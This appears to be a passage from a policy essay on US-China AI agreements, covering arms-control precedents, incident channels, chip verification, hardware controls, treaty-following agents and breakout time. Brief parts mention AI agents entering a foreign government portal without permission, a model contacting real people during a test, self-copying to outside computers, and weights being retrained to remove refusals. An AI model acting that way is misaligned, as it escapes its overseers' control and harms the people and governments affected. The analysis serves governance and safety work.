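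It worked fairly well in its first decade. American intelligence once spotted what looked like new missile silos, which would have broken another 1972 agreement. The Soviet delegates said they were command posts, and Soviet crews eventually laid out the parts for American satellites to see. According to Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most early disputes fell into grey areas of the text, and the two governments settled them with agreed statements. One statement, completed in 1978, defined testing equipment "in an ABM mode", after the Americans had complained about air-defence radars at a missile test range.

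The radar near Krasnoyarsk was a much harder case. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to run a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American intelligence found one under construction in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. Soviet delegates told the commission that it was for tracking objects in space. The Americans didn't believe them, and the commission made no further progress.

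Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet experts to explain why Moscow built the radar at Krasnoyarsk. A permitted site in the far north would have been extremely cold and had no infrastructure. After a long internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the cheaper site, and the space-tracking story served as cover. If this account is right, the military deliberately broke the treaty to save money, not to start a secret missile defence, and left the diplomats to defend the breach. By December 1986 a Communist Party official had written in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty, but Moscow kept to its public story for almost three more years.

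In July 1988 Reagan's national security adviser, Colin Powell, reported in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the president's advisers were also divided over whether to call the radar a "material breach", which would have entitled the United States to suspend part or all of the treaty. Supporters thought this was the only honest course. Opponents pointed out that no agency wanted to suspend anything, so the declaration would look weak, and that it might prompt Congress to pass a law keeping the country in the treaty. A review meeting in Geneva that August ended without a settlement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the Americans said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood.

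Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987, and he wanted a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. American officials looked for a way to let him back down. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* considered pairing the radar's removal with a joint statement on the ABM Treaty and letting the Soviets salvage some of their investment. In September 1989 Moscow agreed to remove the radar without conditions. The next month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation of the treaty and that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. Demolition began in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

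The commission deserves little credit for this outcome. It could clear up a misunderstanding, but it couldn't make a government admit to a lie. The admission came about because of a new Soviet leader and the American refusal to sign anything else. Patience also helped, because the ABM Treaty would not have lasted until 1989 if Washington had abandoned it over an unfinished radar.

The commission did worse in the 1990s, when it had to decide which missile defences the treaty restricted. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles but not against shorter-range ones, and it did not define the difference. According to Podvig, the United States proposed in 1993 to count a system as short-range if nobody had tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres a second. Russia also wanted to limit the interceptor's speed to 3 kilometres a second. The experts deadlocked. In January 1995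 the United States unilaterally declared that one disputed system complied and took the question to the presidents. The two governments signed protocols in September 1997 that still did not settle how to treat the fastest interceptors.

Negotiators who try to define a dangerous AI model could easily repeat that argument. One government may want to count only what a model has done in tests, while the other may want to count what it could do, or how much computing power went into it. A later faction can also reinterpret a vague threshold. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a "broad" reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed far more testing of space-based defences. The older reading eventually prevailed, and Podvig credits the US Senate for this more than Soviet protests.

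### Designing the incident channel

Neither government has said what counts as an AI incident. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes the channel as covering serious incidents that involve each country's models, which is also ambiguous because anyone can download and modify many of the leading Chinese models. If a criminal in Brazil alters one and it attacks a bank, it isn't obvious whether the model is still China's or whether Beijing would know anything about the attack.

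A workable threshold would name specific events rather than ask officials to judge what is "serious". Three candidates are a model copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control, a model entering a foreign government's network without permission, and the theft of an advanced model. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal in June 2026 would fit the second if the rule covers third countries. The Anthropic model that contacted real people during a British security test would fit none of the three, so negotiators who wanted to hear about such cases would need to add a fourth event. A list like this will miss some incidents, but it makes it harder for an official who wants to stay silent to argue that a listed event doesn't count.

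The channel also needs people to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreement can't make a minister talk, but it can require each government to keep a duty officer on call and to confirm every message. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange routine notices around the clock. The agreement should assign these duties to a post, so that they continue when the person holding it leaves. It could also let two offices in each capital send warnings independently, so that neither could block a warning.

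Separate deadlines would keep the slowest agency from holding up the whole message.

| Step | Possible deadline | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a message has arrived | 1 hour | The duty officer who receives it |
| Say what kind of event occurred and whether it is continuing | 24 hours after any agency learns of it | Either of two named offices |
| Share technical details | 14 days, unless the sender invokes an escape clause | The testing bodies |

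Intelligence officials could then protect their sources by delaying the last step without blocking the first warning. In exchange for allowing a delay, the treaty might require a fuller briefing later and ban another use of the clause for six months.

Real incidents should be rare, so it could take years to have ten to review for how each government behaved. Monthly test messages would provide a record much sooner. Operators in Washington and Moscow used to test their hotline every hour. If the Chinese side missed three tests out of ten, American officials would learn that the line was badly staffed before they needed it, and neither government would have lost face over an accident. But missed tests are poor evidence of what a government would do with an embarrassing secret, so an unreported incident that came to light later should count for much more than a late reply.

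Direct contact between the testing bodies would help officials work out whether an event was an accident. CAISI's staff and researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory could compare how they measure a model's ability to hack, and agree on the terms to use in warnings. The Krasnoyarsk dispute shows that such contact has limits, since experts under instructions will repeat the official story. The contacts may also meet resistance in Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A shared glossary for testers is probably modest enough to go ahead despite that objection.

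The Chinese and US militaries already have a working group on crisis communication, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). If negotiators keep this group separate from the AI channel rather than merging the two, a dispute over chips could disrupt the Treasury's talks without stopping the military ones.

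The same reasoning favours small, separable obligations. The incident channel, the talks between testers and the promise of human control over weapons could each continue if another failed. But separating them gives up leverage, which the United States used to get the Krasnoyarsk radar removed, partly by refusing to sign anything else until it was gone. Linkage can also block an agreement that both sides want, as happened when Russia's parliament made its approval of nuclear arms cuts depend on the missile-defence protocols. A reasonable compromise would be to let a late report or missed meeting affect only the agreement it falls under, and to link agreements only over a large and deliberate breach.

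### How long a breach can last

The United States could tolerate the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years because it was never finished. According to Powell's memo, the agencies agreed that the rule on location was essential because such radars take years to build, so a breach would give plenty of warning.

AI gives much less time to respond. Suppose a banned training run would produce a dangerous model in 120 days, and the other side would need 30 days to notice the run and another 60 to protect itself. That leaves 30 days for talks. If better methods cut the run to 80 days, the other side would notice it 10 days too late to protect itself. A commission that met twice a year would be useless in either case. A rule that waited for a second breach would also be useless unless the parties checked compliance at least every few weeks.

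How much to tolerate therefore depends on the obligation. The parties can be patient about a late technical report or a missed test message, but they can tolerate very little when the obligation is a limit on training. The first breach of such a limit might be the only one that matters, and an accident is a less plausible explanation because nobody trains an advanced model by mistake. Earlier detection would recover some of the lost time, but that depends more on technical monitoring than on treaty wording.

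### Drafting before the crisis

AI can also advance faster than governments can negotiate. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that binding global rules on AI may become possible only after a disaster. It proposes that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties before then. These treaties would set out agreed red lines and be divided into modules that leaders could adopt separately. AI security institutes would have a formal mandate to act in a crisis, and governments would define beforehand which conditions trigger emergency powers.

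This would suit divided governments, because a crisis temporarily weakens the people who usually block agreements. The paper cites the 2008 financial crisis, which led to new international banking rules, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. Chernobyl is the closest precedent for the incident channel. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish technicians had detected the radiation, yet five months later states adopted a convention that requires them to report such accidents. Diplomats could move so quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The convention also let each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, which made it easier for the armed forces to accept.

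Crises don't always make agreement easier. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning, and that pandemic worsened relations between Washington and Beijing. If a Chinese model caused a blackout in Texas, American hawks might gain more from it than negotiators with a draft treaty. Leaders may also accept terms in a panic that their successors don't want to keep. Still, a draft takes few resources to prepare, and it would at least give officials who wanted an agreement something to show a frightened president.

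### Whether the wording matters

Some scholars think this attention to terms is misplaced. In reply to Chayes and Chayes, Downs and colleagues argue that states comply mostly because their treaties require little. They compare such states to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. By their account, the SALT II agreement on nuclear arms would have let total weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They also doubt that treaties tolerate violations mainly to allow for accidents. They argue that leaders keep penalties low because those leaders expect to want to cheat too when an interest group offers enough in return.

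Anton Leicht makes a similar argument about AI in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He thinks the United States wants little from other countries on AI policy, that both great powers are too protective of their models to accept outside checks, and that better drafting can't change either fact. Governments also keep revising their view of what AI is. A bargain that junior officials strike over consumer protection may mean nothing once presidents see AI as a national security issue. Leicht still sees a use for narrow, modular proposals kept "in the drawer" for a crisis, which is much the same work that Chatham House recommends.

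The US-China understandings of 2026 fit this argument fairly well, since none of them has yet required a large sacrifice from either government. Neither Trump nor Xi would give up an advantage he thought decisive, whatever escape clause an agreement included.

Downs and colleagues describe a case in which new terms changed the incentives. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. New rules then required separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked the right certificate. A day in detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost complete. Downs and colleagues reasonably credit the penalty, but it worked because the new rule covered something a port inspector could see.

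Treaty terms might also encourage governments to use the incident channel. A government may stay silent after an accident because it fears embarrassment or new sanctions. American aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots, and since the 1970s they have generally waived penalties for those who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Washington and Beijing could likewise agree to keep warnings confidential and not to use them as grounds for new restrictions. For this to work, Chinese officials would have to believe that the Commerce Department would honour a promise made by the Treasury.

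## Verification and technical limits that depend less on domestic politics

Chinese officials would have less need to trust the Commerce Department if they could see for themselves what American data centres were doing. Verification, the means by which parties check one another's compliance, raises *p*, the chance that a breach is detected, regardless of who ordered it or what the diplomats believed. Some proposals would also physically block forbidden conduct, so that neither a new president nor a disobedient agency could break the promise simply by deciding to.

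Verification and technical limits still depend on domestic politics, because someone has to let the inspectors in, install the equipment and leave it switched on. When a government is divided, they help only if the factions most likely to cheat can't disable them.

### Watching chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and usually several months, so inspectors have something large to look for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking such work into four parts. An inspecting state must confirm that declared computing happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist.

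A state that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of cheating in declared data centres but only 40 per cent in hidden ones, the chance of detection, *p*, is 0.4. The penalty would then have to exceed 25 to deter a breach worth 10, however good the monitoring of declared sites.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do all four parts. The table shows how ready they consider each one, and adds who in the inspected country could most easily weaken it.

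| Method | What it checks | Who would run it | Readiness | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The chips themselves, with software both states accept | Probably hackable today | Agencies that know of flaws in the chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices both states have examined | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Whoever controls the data centre |
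| Power meters and other sensors | Computing beyond what the owner declared | Devices both states have examined | Technical problems remain unsolved | Whoever controls the data centre |
| Whistleblower schemes | Breaches that staff know about | Inspectors, with the host's cooperation | Ready to set up | Security services that punish informants |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Inspectors, with the host's cooperation | Ready to set up | Officials who choose or coach the staff |
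| National intelligence | Anything spies and intercepts can reveal | Each state's own agencies | Already in use | Counter-intelligence services |

Alongside the sensors, inspectors would take random segments of the training that a laboratory had declared, rerun them on chips they trusted, and check whether the results roughly matched. Power readings would then show whether the data centre had used much more electricity than the declared training needed. To protect trade secrets, the host could guard the room containing the trusted chips and let out little more than a pass-or-fail result, while the inspecting state supplied and guarded the chips themselves.

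Insecure chips are a serious obstacle to verification. Researchers working alone on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware, and owners often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

Verification methods that rely on people need no new technology, and large AI projects involve many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But although the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, Vladimir Pasechnik did not defect until about fifteen years after its expansion began. AI also already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

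Overlapping methods help most when they fail independently. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each missed 40 per cent of breaches, and did so independently, only 6.4 per cent of breaches would escape all three. But if one security service could vet the staff, sit in on the interviews and hunt the spies, the three methods would tend to fail together, and the share of breaches escaping all three could be much closer to 40 per cent.

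The hardest claim to check is that no forbidden system exists anywhere, and Patell and Guest cite Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), *Verification for International AI Governance*, on this difficulty. Harack and colleagues analysed several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, according to a summary by IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argued that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. That would remove one of the security agencies' best reasons for refusing inspection, though it wouldn't persuade an agency that wants to keep a forbidden system.

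### Chips that enforce the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could enforce an agreement as well as monitor it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the basic design, which is still a concept. A tamper-proof box would hold each powerful AI chip and a small processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The processor could count the chip's operations, prove to outsiders that the count stayed within an agreed limit, and stop the chip if it did not. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building such devices into new chips and fitting them to existing ones.

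Patell and Guest cite Petrie and colleagues' estimate that the technology might need "several years". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, adopt an earlier estimate of two to five years for chip controls that could withstand a capable state that feared getting caught. Less secure versions might take only months. They think fitting the controls to existing chips could take another one to two years, provided governments were already tracking the chips. If serious work had begun when they published in November 2025, the controls would be in place between late 2028 and late 2032, so they would probably come too late to protect a promise through the change of president in January 2029.

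Baker and colleagues discuss a form of hardware control in which chips slow down unless they regularly receive a digitally signed licence. If both governments had to approve each licence, neither could quietly release its own chips from the limits. But any office that could delay an approval would gain great power. If licences expired every 30 days, the kind of inaction that delayed Lutnick's chip rules could shut down China's data centres.

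Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which each state licenses its own chips and the other can see every licence but can't block it. Neither state could then sabotage the other by delaying licences. But a hostile successor government could openly license forbidden work, and the other side would have a warning but no physical protection. In either version, a military that could order unlocked chips from a domestic factory could avoid the limits, so inspectors would have to watch the factories too.

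### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

Governments could also build the limits into the AI systems they use. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes doing this with AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. These agents would obey instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to use AI to attack each other's power grids. If an American officer told a treaty-following agent to break into a Chinese grid operator's network, the agent would refuse, even if the president had approved the order.

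Maas and Olasunkanmi call this a "self-executing" commitment, provided it proves technically and legally feasible. The technical condition is hard to meet. Patell and Guest point out that users can still get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply train it to stop refusing. A military command that ran its own agents would probably have the weights. The officials with the strongest reason to remove the restriction could therefore do so, and a foreign government would need intrusive monitoring to find out.

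An agent must also interpret the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider both the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties and special rules with a tribunal to settle disputes. A tribunal seems safer when control of a government may change, because a new administration could otherwise give the agent its own interpretation, much as the Reagan administration reinterpreted the ABM Treaty. They also want international law to treat the agents' acts as acts of the state that deploys them, which would make it harder for a government to blame a breach on its software.

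These agents would be most useful against an official who misuses a system that someone else controls. They offer little protection against a leadership that has decided to cheat, since it could retrain the agents or use different ones.

### Chips held abroad as a deposit

Patell and Guest suggest that a state could put something valuable in escrow in advance, with a third party holding it on agreed conditions, and lose it if the state broke its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If the United States broke the agreement, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

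Unlike an audience cost, losing the chips would hurt any American government, regardless of who had made the promise. The threat of losing chips worth 15 could deter a new president who valued a breach at 12, even one who had campaigned against the agreement and did not care about its reputation.

Patell and Guest prefer chips that can stay abroad indefinitely, because a government that could recover its deposit on a fixed date might wait until then to cheat. They also see a risk that a deposit large enough to deter a breach would be too large for politicians to accept, and that the power shift problem could later make even that deposit trivial. A newly powerful state might also take the chips back by force, although the host could try to destroy them first. They think the US government is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today, and they doubt that the case for doing so is clear.

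A hostile administration could also defeat the arrangement through neglect. AI chips typically last only a few years, so an administration that stopped replacing them would have little left to lose by the end of its term. The Bureau of Industry and Security could slow the deposit from the start by delaying the export licences.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies have already completed. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025)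 into declared sites that inspectors could monitor.

They accept that the political will for this does not exist and outline a gradual path towards it. The early steps include a joint declaration by the two heads of state and secure communication channels between senior officials. The US-China understandings of 2026 have reached roughly that point.

The inspection rules would let a suspected state block an inspection of its own site. A council initially made up of the United States and China would have to agree unanimously to any challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, and the suspected state would have a vote. If the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, but it would also have to approve the inspection team. An agency that wanted to conceal something would only need to persuade its own country's leader to refuse.

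A refused inspection would raise suspicion but be hard to interpret, because agencies also refuse visits to protect unrelated secrets. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A two-member council could use a similar rule and allow each inspection unless both governments opposed it. An agency that wanted to keep inspectors out would then have to persuade its leader to break the treaty openly.

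Military sites would be the hardest to inspect. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners at sensitive facilities, since armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any inspection. That might win their consent, but inspection would then be lightest at the sites where a secret project would be easiest to protect. Inspectors could end up like the experts who visited Russia's biological sites in the 1990s but never saw the main military laboratories.

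*Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need the suspected state's approval from those that need little or no access. The draft relies on both. It lets each state use its own intelligence agencies, forbids the other from interfering with them, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

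The enforcement rules are poorly suited to a divided government. The council could demand more monitoring or call for sanctions, but the accused state could veto these measures too. As a last resort, any member could then take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, without the council's prior approval. The draft also directs members to assume that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This treats each state as a unitary actor, so a military laboratory that exceeded the limits without its president's knowledge could bring an attack on the whole country.

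Under the draft, a government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A disorganised government might miss both deadlines while it was asking its agencies what had happened. A government that discovers a forbidden run must report it and stop it. The draft would be safer if it also barred attacks on governments that did both promptly. Members promise not to retaliate against justified strikes, but few leaders would keep that promise after a foreign air force destroyed one of their data centres.

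The withdrawal clause places the heaviest demands on the government least likely to cooperate. A state could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over. A faction that came to power intending to build superintelligence would have strong reasons to expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

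They mention stronger options left out of the draft, including placing chips in third countries, licences that several states must approve, and switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's clusters. These would put physical obstacles in the way of a hostile successor but would also create new dangers. For example, a Chinese hardliner with access to such a switch might use it during a crisis over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI.

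### How much time verification buys

Most monitoring equipment stops being useful once a government expels the inspectors and disconnects the sensors. The other side is then left with only the breakout time, which is the time between a state's open or secret exit from an agreement and its acquisition of the dangerous capability. The term is familiar from nuclear diplomacy, where negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb.

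For AI, breakout time depends heavily on how many chips the departing state holds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at an optimistic but realistic rate, would need two years to complete 10²⁴ operations. Nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would take. If it took 10²⁶ operations, and the work could be divided perfectly among any number of chips, 1,600 H100s would need two years at the same rate. Historically, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, so after two more years of progress, the same chips could reach that capability nine times faster.

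| H100s available | Chance that others find them | Training time today | After two years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3.2 years | 130 days |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 117 days | 13 days |
| 100,000 | Very good | 12 days | Just over 1 day |

A real breakout would take longer, because engineers would also have to prepare the data, repair faults and test the model. But the table shows why finding a data centre is not enough, since a new government could use 100,000 chips before anyone had time to respond, even if everyone knew where they were. It also shows why Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms, which could make a hidden cluster that is too small to matter today dangerous within a few years.

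Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the breakout time to perhaps a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the chips have many beneficial uses and they believe monitoring can work. Their choice is easier to justify if the main risk is secret cheating than if it is a successor government that openly leaves the agreement and keeps its chips.

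A longer breakout time lets a counterpart tolerate more political instability. In the earlier example, China would lose 10 from a reversal and 0.5 from a safeguard, so without useful warning it could accept at most a 5 per cent chance of reversal. If the breakout time let China protect itself in three cases out of four, the expected loss from a reversal would fall to 2.5. China could then accept a chance of up to 20 per cent, leaving aside any loss from the later protection. It could rely for a year on a promise with a 15 per cent annual risk of a type shift, which would be too risky without the warning.

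The warning has to come early enough for the other government to overcome its own divisions and act. In 2026, about six months passed between Trump's first approval of action against chip diversion and the remote-access rule. A rival training a model on 10,000 chips for 117 days would have finished before Washington acted.
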